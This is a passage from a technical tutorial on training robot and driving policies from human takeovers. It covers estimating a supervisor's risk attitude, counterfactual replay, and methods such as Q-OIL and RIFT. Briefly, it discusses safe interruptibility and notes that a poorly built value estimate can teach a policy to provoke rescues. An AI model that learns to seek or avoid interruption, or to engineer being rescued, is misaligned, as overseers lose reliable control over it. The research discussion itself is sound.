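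Tests for excess caution need to count inaction, delay and requests for help separately. Suppose a cart goes fast on 90% of its jobs and calls a person for the other 10%, which takes 60 seconds each time. Its completed passes average 12 seconds. Averaging over all jobs, including those the cart refused, gives 16.8 seconds and reveals the delay. Ankile and colleagues similarly report completed tasks per minute of robot time, including the minutes lost on failures. A request for help is excess caution only if the cart could have stayed within the limit without asking.

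### Replaying takeovers

These tests can show that a policy is too cautious, but not which takeovers made it so. Counterfactual replay can help identify those takeovers. In the largest published example, the self-driving car company Waymo replayed the occasions when operators had switched off automated driving during 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 (Schwall et al., 2020, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*).

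The researchers gave the simulator the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data. The software version that had been driving then drove the simulated car for a few seconds. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.

An overlap in the replay didn't yet count as a collision, because the other road users had been reacting to the human's driving. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, an automated car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The operator takes over and keeps up the speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the automated car slows down and the recorded car behind drives straight through it. After any overlap, the researchers replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve, and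 checked again.

Of the disengagements, 27 led to simulated contact and more than 99.9% did not, which implies a total of more than 27,000. That total includes every switch out of automated driving, and only a tiny fraction had to do with safety, so the 99.9% doesn't measure how often operators were needlessly nervous. Judging their caution would require the share of simulated contacts among takeovers they made because they feared a collision.

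The replay still changed the safety record considerably, adding simulated contacts to the 20 actual ones for a total of 47. In one simulated contact, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign and struck the side of the car, which had braked from 44 to 31 miles an hour.

Some verdicts depended on assumptions about how other people would behave. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down Waymo's lane late at night. The researchers assumed that its driver was impaired or exhausted and wouldn't swerve, so the replay ended in a head-on collision. If they had assumed an alert driver, the takeover might have looked unnecessary. Their models also produced only one response to each situation, although real people vary. The researchers call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

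A replay without contact can still be a near miss. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) grades simulated encounters by the lowest time to collision. A time of zero is a crash, anything up to half a second is a near-crash, and two further grades cover times up to two seconds. Such grades provide more information from each replay. But the other vehicle in these simulations follows a fixed path, a problem that Waymo's model of human reactions was meant to solve.

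Zhou and colleagues sort takeovers without replaying their outcomes. A model trained on the car's past driving predicts where each nearby road user could be one second later. If the model gave the actual position a probability below 0.01%, the method treats that moment as unfamiliar. It takes the earliest unfamiliar moment before the takeover as the start of the cause. If it finds none, it labels the takeover "casual" and drops it from training.

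The method recognised 92.5% of 2,400 casual cases, but these were frames from normal driving that the researchers assumed to be casual, not real takeovers. Real casual takeovers are probably harder to recognise, because people are most likely to be nervous when something unfamiliar happens. If a pedestrian suddenly speeds up and the driver takes over, the method identifies a cause even if the car would have coped. The method could help a team choose which takeovers to replay first, but it doesn't show which were needed.

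Newer research also tries to separate failures that a car's planner could have avoided from unavoidable ones. *XMind* (2026), which lets a driving system look up the simulated outcomes of earlier choices, describes this work and notes how hard it is to predict what would have happened if the car had acted differently. The distinction is useful for takeovers. If the simulated car would have crashed whatever it did in its last second, the crash is poor evidence that its last action was reckless, and the team should look for an earlier mistake.

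### Two hundred takeovers at the gap

Suppose the warehouse has logged 200 takeovers from fast passes, and boxes sometimes stick out into the gap. The team replays each takeover 500 times, with small random changes in wheel grip and sensor noise. The takeover was needed if the chance of a scrape was above about 5.1%, the point at which the fast pass is no longer quicker on average.

| Takeovers | Chance of a scrape at full speed | Average fast pass | Average slow pass | Effect of each takeover |
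|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 with a clear gap | 1% | 12 s | 20.2 s | Loses 8.2 s |
| 30 with a box in the gap | 20% | 50 s | 20.2 s | Saves 29.8 s |
| 10 that the simulator couldn't reproduce | Unknown | Unknown | 20.2 s | Unknown |

The 160 unneeded takeovers added 1,312 seconds in total, and the 30 needed ones saved 894. A cart will creep through clear gaps if it copies every takeover and hit boxes if it ignores them all. The replay results suggest teaching it to slow down for boxes. The ten unknown cases should stay labeled unknown, since the simulator may have failed on them because something unusual was happening.

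If each takeover had been replayed only once, with a 20% chance of a scrape, about 24 of the 30 needed takeovers would have ended without one and looked unneeded. The limit on harm also still applies. If the warehouse allows only one scrape in 200 passes, the cart can't go fast every time the gap is clear.

All of these verdicts depend on the simulator's scrape rates. If real scrapes are more than about 5.6 times as common as simulated ones at both speeds, going slowly is better even in a clear gap, and all 160 verdicts reverse. If real scrapes are only a quarter as common, even the 30 takeovers for boxes were unnecessary. More replays wouldn't reveal either error, because every replay would use the same scrape rates.

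Simulated traffic that can't react produces too many collisions, which makes takeovers look needed and preserves the supervisor's caution. For serious harms, it is worse to simulate people who react too well, because the simulation then produces too few collisions and the team may train away caution that was protecting someone.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes checking a simulator by driving real cars on a closed course to see whether, for example, they brake the way the simulated ones do. How other people would have reacted is harder to check. The warehouse team can replay passes that the supervisor allowed to finish, because it knows how those ended. If the simulator predicts 20 scrapes in 2,000 such passes and the log contains 60, its predictions for the takeovers are unreliable too. Agreement would be only partly reassuring, since supervisors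 tend to allow the passes that look easy.

### Harms too rare to test

If a policy causes harm with probability p on each independent run, its chance of completing n runs without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest harm rate still plausible at 95% confidence after n harmless runs. So 300 harmless runs rule out rates above about 1 in 100, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At 12 seconds a pass, those 30,000 runs would take 100 hours of continuous driving. At the cart's usual 40 passes a day, they would take about two years, and a retrained policy would need new evidence.

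Good policies can fail such a test by bad luck. To show that it meets a limit of one scrape in 200 passes, the cart needs about 600 clean passes. The slow cart scrapes only a fifth as often as that limit allows, but it has just a 55% chance of completing 600 passes without a scrape. If the team slows the cart down after every failed test, its testing method will add excess caution. If the team instead decides beforehand to run about 950 passes and accept at most one scrape, the test gives the same confidence and the slow cart passes 75% of the time.

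Short tests can instead make justified caution look excessive. The slow cart's delay is obvious after a few passes, but the fast cart has a 37% chance of completing 100 passes without a scrape. If it does, the slow cart's extra time looks wasted, even if the warehouse has set a limit on scrapes that only the slow cart meets. Before testing, the team should therefore use that limit to calculate how many runs it needs.

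Simulation can supply 30,000 passes overnight, but clean passes only put an upper limit on the rate of harms that the simulator can produce. If boxes fall from shelves in the warehouse but never in the simulator, a million clean passes provide no evidence about the risk from falling boxes. A supervisor who slows the cart under a badly stacked shelf may be preventing an accident that no test has included.

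## Estimating the supervisor's risk attitude apart from the task's costs

At the warehouse gap, where a fast pass takes 10 seconds and has a 1% chance of a 200-second scrape, a single takeover fits at least four explanations:

- The supervisor knows the odds but judges by CVaR, at a level below 18%.
- The supervisor judges by the average but believes that more than 5.1% of fast passes end in a scrape.
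- The supervisor judges by the average and knows the odds, but counts a scrape as worse than about 1,111 seconds of delay, perhaps because it breaks stock.
- The supervisor dislikes fast driving in itself, by more than the 8.2 seconds it saves on average.

More takeovers at the same gap won't separate risk aversion from a higher cost. If a pass takes T seconds and has a chance p of a scrape that adds C seconds, and p is no larger than α, its CVaR is

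T + p × C / α.

Someone who judges by the average but counts the scrape as C/α seconds gets T + p × (C/α), the same number as the CVaR. With C = 200 and α = 18%, C/α is 1,111. A supervisor who uses CVaR at 18% therefore ranks any two options the same way as one who uses the average and counts a scrape as 1,111 seconds, as long as the chance of a scrape is below 18% for both options.

The two supervisors disagree once scrapes become common. Suppose a box sticks out so far that the cart has a 30% chance of scraping it, and the alternative is a detour that takes exactly 250 seconds. The worst 18% of passes are now all scrapes, so the supervisor who uses CVaR at 18% values the pass at 210 seconds and lets the cart go. The averaging supervisor values it at 10 + 0.3 × 1,111 = 343 seconds and takes over.

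This isolates the cost the supervisor assigns to a scrape, because letting the cart go takes only 210 seconds even if it is certain to scrape. Anyone who accepts the official cost of 200 seconds should therefore let it go, however risk-averse they are and whatever odds they believe. The exception is a supervisor who dislikes fast driving enough to give up more than 40 seconds to avoid it.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

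The difficulty at the gap is a special case of a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation can't recover the two parts, because for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

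Three different descriptions of the supervisor at the gap each predict every takeover correctly. The supervisor might want nothing and take over by reflex. They might want only to take over from fast carts, and act perfectly rationally. Or they might want the opposite and always choose the action they like least.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the far-fetched ones. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The far-fetched explanations are barely longer than that, while a realistic account of someone's goals and biases is a good deal longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner also barely changes the length, so we can't even use simplicity to determine whether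 the supervisor dislikes scrapes or enjoys them.

A blog post about the same result, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, contrasts preferences with scientific theories. If two theories always make the same predictions, we can use either. Likewise, we can use any of the explanations to predict the supervisor's next takeover. But driving a cart unsupervised requires knowing what the supervisor was trying to achieve, and the explanations differ completely on that.

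The proof rules out inference from behaviour alone, but there are several replies to it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods work well on many well-specified problems. They also point out that people often agree when they judge others to be irrational, so they must share some assumptions about how goals lead to actions. Engineers could build such assumptions into a learning method.

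A warehouse team also has an easier option, which is to measure most of the task's costs directly with a stopwatch and repair bills. With those costs fixed, only the planner is unknown, and the team can restrict it to a family of reasonable risk attitudes, such as CVaR at some level. This restriction rules out a supervisor who prefers scrapes to avoiding them, and the team can't prove from any log that it is right, but it is a much safer assumption than treating every takeover as a correct judgement about the task.

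### Working out which odds a person acts on

Singh and colleagues restrict the planner to coherent risk measures, a family that includes CVaR. These measures follow four rules. A cost that is never higher than another can't be rated riskier. Adding a fixed amount to a cost raises its risk by that amount, and doubling a cost doubles its risk. The risk of two costs combined is never greater than the sum of their separate risks.

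Since the cart has only two outcomes, the set of distributions that defines such a measure is a range of scrape probabilities, and the supervisor plans for the highest one. Under CVaR at 18%, the highest scrape probability for a fast pass is 1% / 0.18 = 5.6%.

The supervisor's choices narrow the range. If the supervisor lets the cart go fast when the alternative is certain to take 25 seconds, 10 + 200q is at most 25, so q, the upper end, is at most 7.5%. If they take over when the alternative is certain to take 20 seconds, q is at least 5%. Together, the two choices put α between about 13% and 20%.

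When the costs are known, the basic algorithm by Singh and colleagues starts with every possible probability distribution over the outcomes. For each observed action, it calculates the highest risk the person could have assigned to that action while still considering it the best available. It then discards every distribution under which the action's expected cost would exceed that value. In a simulation with three outcomes, the remaining set was close to the true set after about 20 observed situations.

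The remaining set always contains the supervisor's true set, so a machine that plans with it assigns every option at least as much risk as the supervisor does. With only a few observations, the method can therefore make a policy more cautious than the supervisor.

When the costs are unknown too, the method estimates products. Let v_j be the probability that the person acts on for outcome j, and c_h the weight they put on cost h, such as delay or damage, with each set of numbers adding up to 1. Then

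z_jh = v_j × c_h.

Summing the products over all outcomes gives c_h, and summing them over all costs gives v_j. In a simulated test with 200 demonstrations, the recovered cost weights clustered near the true ones, but the researchers can't guarantee this in general. The method would fail at the gap because damage happens only in a scrape. Choices there can be used to recover only the probability of a scrape multiplied by the weight on damage, which is the C/α problem again.

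Singh and colleagues tested a version for sequences of decisions on ten people in a driving simulator. The participants had to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead carried on, accelerated or braked, each with a 30% probability, or changed lanes, with a 10% probability. Participants knew the four possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, they drove for one minute to provide training data and another to provide test data. The researchers fitted a six-part cost and a risk measure to each driver's data, then compared the predictions with those of a model based only on average cost.

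The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leading car better for all ten drivers, by 2.6% to 22% and about 11% on average. The driver with the largest improvement stayed roughly six car lengths back and drove as if the probability of braking were between 50% and 85%. The two models did about equally well for a driver who stayed about three car lengths back and showed no such bias.

Singh and colleagues argue that changing the cost weights alone couldn't have achieved this, because the most cautious driver's weights were very similar in both models. Most were, but the weight on getting too close to the leading car, the cost most like a scrape, roughly doubled from 0.047 to 0.092. Nobody told the drivers the odds, so a driver who believed that the leader brakes half the time would also look risk-averse. The study is good evidence that modeling risk attitude improves predictions,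 but weaker evidence that the method can separate that attitude from costs and beliefs.

### Why one gap is not enough

Another way to describe a risk attitude is a utility function, which states how good or bad each total outcome is for the person. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, take the reward as known and assume that the person maximizes

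E[U(total reward)].

If the utility function U is a straight line, the person is risk-neutral. If it flattens out as rewards grow, the person is risk-averse.

For the cart, we can use D(t), how bad a total of t seconds feels, scaled so that D(10) = 0 and D(20) = 1. If a scrape feels about equally bad on a fast and a slow pass, the takeover implies that D(210) is above 111. A risk-neutral supervisor would have D(210) = 20, because going from 10 to 210 seconds adds 20 times as much time as going from 10 to 20.

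We can't infer from the takeover how bad a 60-second total feels to the supervisor. D(60) could be anywhere between 1 and D(210), so two supervisors who always agree at the gap might disagree about whether the cart should wait for a forklift to clear the way.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that such disagreements can be severe. They construct cases where two utility functions both fit all of a person's behavior in one environment but share no optimal policy after the odds or the rewards change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost optimal under one fitting function can be far from optimal under another.

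Watching the supervisor in several environments helps because each one rules out more functions. If the supervisor prefers a certain 60 seconds to a 10-second pass with a 10% chance of a scrape, D(60) must be less than a tenth of D(210). Lazzati and Metelli prove that observing optimal behaviour under every possible combination of odds and rewards identifies the utility function exactly if there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. No team could collect that much data, but the proof shows that varied odds and stakes are more informative than thousands of repetitions at one gap.

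Their model applies the utility function to the total reward, so a choice can depend on the reward already collected. They asked 15 people from their lab how they would play a five-step game with money rewards, and 10 gave answers that depended on the amount already won. A supervisor who is behind schedule may likewise treat the same gap differently at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon, and would look inconsistent in a log that omits the delay so far.

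Lazzati and Metelli call learning the reward and the utility function together the most interesting and challenging version of the problem, and it remains open. They also describe an alternative in which Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how a person plans. The network could in principle represent any attitude to risk, but it needs many demonstrations and doesn't produce a simple description of the attitude that a team could apply to a new task.

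### Choosing the questions

A supervisor's ordinary work may never include the choices that would reveal their attitude to risk, but a team can ask the supervisor about such choices. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) developed a method intended for automated investment advice. In its simplest form, the person chooses between two random losses, and the software uses the answers so far to pick the next pair.

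The method starts with a list of candidates, each combining a cost function with a risk measure. For each answer, it calculates every candidate's regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one by that candidate's standards. After several answers, a candidate's probability is proportional to

exp(−k × total regret),

where a larger k makes the method commit faster but raises the chance of settling on the wrong candidate.

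Questions with only two levels of cost can't be used to estimate a supervisor's risk attitude. If two routes both take 10 seconds and differ only in the chance of a scrape, everyone who dislikes scrapes picks the route with the lower chance, whatever their risk attitude. A third level makes the question informative. Suppose both routes still take 10 seconds, but one has a 5% chance of adding the 200-second scrape and the other has a 25% chance of adding a 50-second wait. The scrape route is better on average, at 20 seconds against 22.5, but a supervisor who uses CVaR at any level below 20% prefers the route with the wait. So would someone who judges by the average but counts a scrape as more than 250 seconds, so one question is rarely enough.

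To choose the next question, the software can take the two most likely candidates for the supervisor and score each question by multiplying each candidate's regret about the other's choice. For the CVaR supervisor and the averaging supervisor who counts a scrape as 1,111 seconds, the ordinary gap scores zero because they make the same choice. The box with a 30% chance of a scrape scores about 3,700, because the CVaR supervisor would rate the detour 40 seconds worse than the pass, and the averaging supervisor would rate the pass 93 seconds worse than the detour.

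In simulations with 36 candidates, random questions also found the right candidate, but they took up to 5,000 rounds, and chosen questions were much faster. Cheng and colleagues also prove that a single question can be enough if the costs are known, but it needs as many options as there are candidate attitudes. For 12 attitudes, the supervisor would have to compare 12 gambles with up to 25 different outcomes, which few people could do reliably.

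The tests used only simulated respondents, who never made a mistake. When the true attitude wasn't on the list, the software chose the closest candidate and treated it as the answer. If a team's list varied only the CVaR level and kept the official scrape cost, the method could label a supervisor risk-averse with great confidence when the supervisor is worried about broken stock.

### Gains, losses and distorted odds

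CVaR and utility functions describe fairly orderly preferences. Prospect theory, from behavioural economics, tries to describe what people actually do. It assumes that they see outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and usually give losses more weight. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, fit models of this kind to sequences of choices by adjusting the parameters until the predicted choices match the observed ones. The standard value function is

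v(y) = k₊ (y − y₀)^ζ₊ for outcomes y above the reference point y₀, and −k₋ (y₀ − y)^ζ₋ otherwise.

Here k₊ and k₋ set how strongly gains and losses count, and the exponents set how quickly further gains or losses stop mattering.

The reference point can determine whether a supervisor takes over. Suppose both exponents are 1 and a lost second counts six times as much as a gained one. If the supervisor expects a pass to take 20 seconds, a clean fast pass is a gain of 10 seconds and a scrape is a loss of 190. The fast pass is worth 0.99 × 10 − 6 × 0.01 × 190 = −1.5 and the slow one −6 × 0.001 × 200 = −1.2, so the supervisor takes over. If the supervisor expects a pass to take 10 seconds, even a clean slow pass is a loss. The slow pass is then worth −61.2 and the fast one −12, so the supervisor does not take over. A supervisor who gets used to a fast cart may therefore stop taking over without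 becoming any less averse to losses.

Ratliff and Mazumdar tested their method on a simple grid world and on a model of ride-sharing passengers facing changing prices, which they built from a company's prices and travel times. Their method applies the value function to the difference between the outcome and what the person expected, which fits the idea of a shifting reference point.

Prospect theory also holds that people exaggerate small probabilities. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, use this common formula for losses:

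w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).

With δ = 0.7, the fast pass's 1% chance counts as 3.8% and the slow pass's 0.1% chance as 0.8%. CVaR multiplies both chances by the same factor, but this formula multiplies the smaller one by a larger factor. If seconds otherwise count equally, the fast pass then counts as 17.6 seconds and the slow one as 21.6, so this supervisor wouldn't take over. At δ = 0.5, the figures are 26.7 and 25.9, so the supervisor would take over.

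Kwon and colleagues surveyed 30 people in the United States about a yellow traffic light. Participants imagined returning a rental car. Stopping would make them late and cost them a fine, while accelerating risked a $500 ticket if the light turned red. The light had either a 5% or a 95% chance of turning red. Some questions gave no odds, some stated them, and others described what had happened to 380 earlier cars. Participants had either eight seconds or unlimited time to answer.

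More people chose to stop than to accelerate even when the chance of a red light was only 5% and accelerating was better on average. This held whichever kind of information they received, so stating the odds doesn't seem to be enough to remove this caution. The study treats stopping at 5% as a bias about risk, but participants could equally have stopped because running a red light is illegal and dangerous, which the $500 may not fully account for.

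Kwon and colleagues compare prospect theory with a simpler model in which people usually choose the better option but make random errors. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(θ × its expected reward), where θ measures how consistent the person is. At θ = 0 the person chooses at random, so the worse of two options is never the more likely choice under this model. If the costs and odds are right, random errors alone can't explain why the warehouse supervisor takes over on 60% of fast passes.

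But we can't tell from the 60% takeover rate how risk-averse the supervisor is. A mildly risk-averse supervisor who uses CVaR at 15% would rate the slow pass 2 seconds better than the fast one, and a strongly risk-averse supervisor who uses CVaR at 5% would rate it 26 seconds better. Both would take over 60% of the time if the first had θ = 0.2 and the second chose more erratically, with θ = 0.016. If the slow pass took 5 seconds longer, the first supervisor's takeover rate would fall to about 35%, but the second's would fall only to 58%. We can therefore learn more about risk aversion from how the rate changes with the stakes than from the rate itself.

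### A model fitted to takeovers

The studies described so far in this section fitted their models to continuous driving, stated choices or simulated decisions, not to takeovers. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) did use takeovers, but its model includes neither the odds nor the costs of harm.

Their model assumes that a supervisor imagines how the robot moves and judges whether it can still avoid an obstacle. A safe set contains all the positions and headings from which the robot can avoid a collision if it steers as well as possible. The supervisor's imagined safe set may be smaller than the true one, because they underestimate how sharply the robot can turn or because they add a safety margin. The supervisor takes over when the robot reaches the edge of the imagined set, with some random error.

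To fit the model, the researchers calculate V(x), a score for how safe each situation x is under an imagined turning ability. If x₁ to x_n are the situations in which the supervisor took over, the estimated margin is the average score,

μ = (V(x₁) + … + V(x_n)) / n,

and the spread of the scores gives the random error. The researchers repeat this for a range of turning abilities and keep the one that makes the observed takeovers most likely. In principle, this can separate a false belief about turning from a safety margin. Underestimating the turning ability mostly moves the edge outwards along the robot's approach, while a margin moves it outwards on every side.

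Twelve people aged 18 to 29 took part, and the analysis covers 11 of them. After steering a simulated robot for a minute, they watched robots drive towards obstacles and decided when to step in. Of the 440 takeovers, 397 (90%) came while the robot was still in the true safe set and could have turned away in time. These takeovers were early but not necessarily unneeded, because the supervisor's task was to prevent a crash.

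The participants then supervised teams of robots, which detected each obstacle with 80% probability. Participants could remove an obstacle if they thought a robot had missed it, but they lost half as many points for a removal as for a crash. A removal was a false alarm if all nearby robots had detected the obstacle and would have avoided it. The robots turned away at the edge of one of three sets.

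| Where the robots turned away | Earlier takeovers inside this set | Average false alarms per trial | Compared with the true safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the true safe set | 397 of 440 | 12.54 | 100% |
| Edge of the set learned from the supervisor | 220 of 440 | 7.31 | 58% |
| Edge of a safe set computed with obstacles twice as large | 115 of 440 | 4.68 | 37% |

The drop to 58% was statistically significant and close to the 55% that the model had predicted from the earlier takeovers. But trust ratings didn't improve significantly (p = 0.21), and participants didn't clearly prefer robots that used the learned set to those that stayed far from every obstacle. The robots that stayed far away led to even fewer false alarms, though the difference wasn't significant.

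This method accommodates a supervisor's caution without removing it. The robots turn away earlier than safety requires so that the supervisor has less reason to step in. That saves the supervisor's attention, but a robot that later works alone would keep making the same detours.

The method also can't distinguish a supervisor who dreads crashes from one who keeps the same distance out of habit, because it would fit the same margin to both. It assumes that supervisors never let a robot leave the true safe set, and McPherson and colleagues excluded people whose learned set violated this assumption, so a reckless supervisor couldn't have shown up in the results. The distrust model that Zhong and colleagues built for drivers includes a personal takeover threshold, but it also leaves out the odds and severity of harm.

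Methods for estimating risk attitude from ordinary choices would need a few changes to work on takeovers. For example, taking over requires effort. If that effort is worth 2 seconds, the supervisor takes over at the gap only if α is below 15%, not 18%. A model that ignores the effort would make supervisors look less risk-averse than they are. The model would also need to account for supervisors comparing the policy with their own driving, which they may overrate.

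Moments without a takeover are harder to interpret. A supervisor who lets the cart approach the gap for another second hasn't yet accepted the fast pass, because they can still stop it. If they don't step in at the last moment when they could, that is better evidence that they accept it, provided they were paying attention.

### A procedure for the warehouse

A team can get a useful estimate without solving all of these problems, because it controls what the supervisor sees and can change the stakes. It should first set the task's costs using timings and repair bills, and ask supervisors which harms are missing from the bills. During the tests, a screen should show what the cart has detected, its planned path, and how often it has scraped a shelf in similar gaps.

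The table shows what four supervisors would do. Before they see the cart's record, all of them take over at the ordinary gap. One uses CVaR at 15%, one believes that 6% of fast passes end in a scrape, one counts a scrape as 1,333 seconds, and one dislikes fast driving as much as losing 12 seconds.

| Supervisor | Ordinary gap, with the cart's record on screen | Padded shelves, where a scrape costs nothing | 30% chance of a scrape, or a certain 250-second detour |
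|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to risk | Takes over | Lets it go | Lets it go |
| Wrong about the odds | Lets it go | Lets it go | Lets it go |
| Counts a scrape as worse | Takes over | Lets it go | Takes over |
| Dislikes fast driving | Takes over | Takes over | Lets it go |

Each supervisor produces a different pattern if the padding also protects the stock and supervisors believe the record on the screen. The team can check whether they believe it by asking them for the odds before and after they see it. Fear of blame would produce the same pattern as a costlier scrape, so the team should repeat the detour test with no names in the incident report. A habitual safety margin could look like a dislike of fast driving, but the margin should depend more on clearance than on speed.

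Real supervisors will have mixed motives and won't always make the same choice, so the team needs to repeat each test. With 50 passes in each condition, the difference between two takeover rates has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. A drop from 60% to 50% after the team turns on the screen would be little evidence of a mistaken belief, while a drop to 20% would be strong evidence.

If the tests point to risk aversion, the team can estimate α by varying the alternative. Suppose the slow pass carries no risk of a scrape and takes S seconds, and the team finds the S at which the supervisor takes over half the time. The fast pass then counts as S seconds too, so 10 + 2/α = S, and

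α = 2 / (S − 10).

At S = 25, α is about 13%. This halfway point doesn't depend on how consistent the supervisor is, although locating it takes more passes when the supervisor is less consistent. If taking over requires effort, the team should add that effort to S.

It also helps to show several supervisors the same recorded approaches and ask when they would step in. If nearly all of them stop the cart at one particular shelf, the cause is most likely a hazard that the log or the objective leaves out. If only one does, a personal belief, safety margin or attitude to risk is more likely. But supervisors who share the same training or strict manager may also share the same excess caution, so agreement doesn't prove there is a hazard.

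A team can compare supervisors' risk aversion without knowing the true cost of a scrape. If one supervisor's halfway point is 20 seconds and another's is 30, the first treats the fast pass's risk as 10 extra seconds and the second treats it as 20. As long as they agree on the odds and cost of a scrape, the second supervisor's α is half the first's. The team can't determine the level of α until it settles the cost or tests a harm whose probability exceeds α.

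Most of these tests have to be run in a simulator, where there is no risk of damaged shelves or a reprimand, so supervisors may well be bolder there than on the warehouse floor. The team should repeat the ordinary-gap and padded-shelf tests with the real cart, and doubt the α estimated in the simulator if the takeover rates differ.

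## Training on takeovers without adopting the supervisor's caution

A team that has estimated its supervisor's risk attitude still has to train a policy on takeovers influenced by that attitude, and many teams have no estimate. Several recent methods learn from takeovers without assuming that each one reflects a correct judgement about the task. But these methods were mostly designed for supervisors who are late, clumsy or distracted, and a nervous supervisor may be none of these.

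### Letting the task reward decide

If the team has a task reward, it can use the reward to judge which actions are good and treat a takeover as only a change in who is in control. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites a 2016 result by Orseau and Armstrong that supports this approach: Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learns neither to seek interruptions nor to avoid them. It estimates each action's value by assuming that the best known actions will follow, so the supervisor's creeping through the gap doesn't lower the estimated value of the fast approach that came before it.

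However, learning from a sparse reward is slow. In an experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues, four people supervised simulated robot arms. Neither a method that simply added the corrections to its reinforcement learning data nor RLIF, which only penalizes takeovers, learned the tasks in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available.

The researchers' own method, Q-OIL, speeds up learning by using corrections as hints. Each step on which the human acts earns a small bonus b in addition to the task reward r. The method keeps two estimates of an action's value. The task estimate, Q_task, ignores the bonus. The optimistic estimate, which the policy tries to maximize, is trained towards

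Q_opt(s, a) = r + b × (1 if the human acted, otherwise 0) + γ × Q_task(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and a′ is the policy's action there. Because the last term comes from the task estimate, the bonus stays at the step where the human acted. With a single estimate, it would spread backwards to the mistakes that led to the takeover, and the policy would learn to get itself rescued. In tests on simulated arms, success with a single estimate fell as the bonus grew. With two estimates, it stayed steady for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

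The bonus is supposed to fade without a schedule because training draws evenly from all recorded steps. As the supervisor takes over less often, steps with a bonus become a smaller share of the data. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that the optimistic estimate leaves no lasting bias. Their conclusion assumes that the supervisor stops taking over once the policy is good, but a risk-averse supervisor keeps taking over even then.

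A task reward also does little to correct slowness, because each slow step loses so little. With the default settings (bonus b = 0.025, discount factor γ = 0.99), a situation 100 steps from the goal is worth about 0.37. Driving at half speed for one step leaves the cart half a step behind, which lowers that value by 0.0018, about a fourteenth of the bonus. The optimistic estimate is therefore higher for creeping until the supervisor's own steps make up less than about 7% of the slow steps recorded there. Q-OIL also includes a term that imitates the corrections directly, with a fixed weight of 0.1. A team with a cautious supervisor would do well to reduce both the bonus and this weight to zero before training ends.

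The results are otherwise strong. Q-OIL had the highest success rates with the four human supervisors. On three tasks with a real arm, it raised success by 10–50% and the number of successes per 1,000 steps by an average of 90%, while the supervisor did almost 30% less work. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used it to improve a large pretrained model that controls two arms. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, but never did so after the same training without the bonus. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 3 without the bonus.

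None of these experiments included a supervisor who had much to fear from a mistake. In simulation, Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, but they were weak because they often failed at the task, whereas a cautious supervisor succeeds nearly every time but takes too long. The method also depends on what the reward measures. If the reward counts deliveries but not broken stock, training will remove the care that protects the stock.

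### Using a prior policy when there is no reward

Without a task reward, a prior policy can supply the missing information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues designed RIFT to combine it with the takeovers. The policy maximizes the expected value of

the sum over t of γ^t × [−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω × D(π, π₀)],

where φ is the probability of a takeover, D measures how far the policy π departs from the prior policy π₀ in that situation (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and ω is the price of departing. RLIF corresponds to leaving out the prior policy. In the simulated lunar lander, RIFT succeeded in 99% of flights and RLIF in 62%.

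RIFT also withstands random false alarms well, as its results in the lander experiment with random stops show:

| Share of successful flights with a false alarm | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 99% |
| 40% | 58% | 97% |
| 80% | 47% | 92% |
| 95% | 38% | 85% |
| 99% | 59% | 61% |

At 99%, RIFT's advantage disappears. A false alarm ends the flight, so by then the policy hardly ever sees a landing during training.

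Missed takeovers did much less damage. When the simulated supervisor overlooked 90% of the steps where it should have stopped the flight, RIFT still succeeded in 99% of flights. This suggests that a team can discard takeovers it suspects were unneeded with little harm. However, the result slightly overstates RIFT's tolerance for missed takeovers, because a dangerous descent lasts many steps, and a supervisor who overlooks most of them may still stop the flight a moment later.

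A nervous supervisor's false alarms aren't random, so the better test for them is the lander experiment in which the simulated supervisor stopped descents at speeds that the expert itself used. RIFT still landed, though slowly, and sometimes circled back to try again after a failed first attempt. The prior policy preserved the landing behavior but didn't restore the faster descent that the supervisor had wrongly stopped.

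The same happens at the warehouse gap. For a single decision, RIFT chooses each action with a probability proportional to

π₀(a) × e^(−φ(a)/ω).

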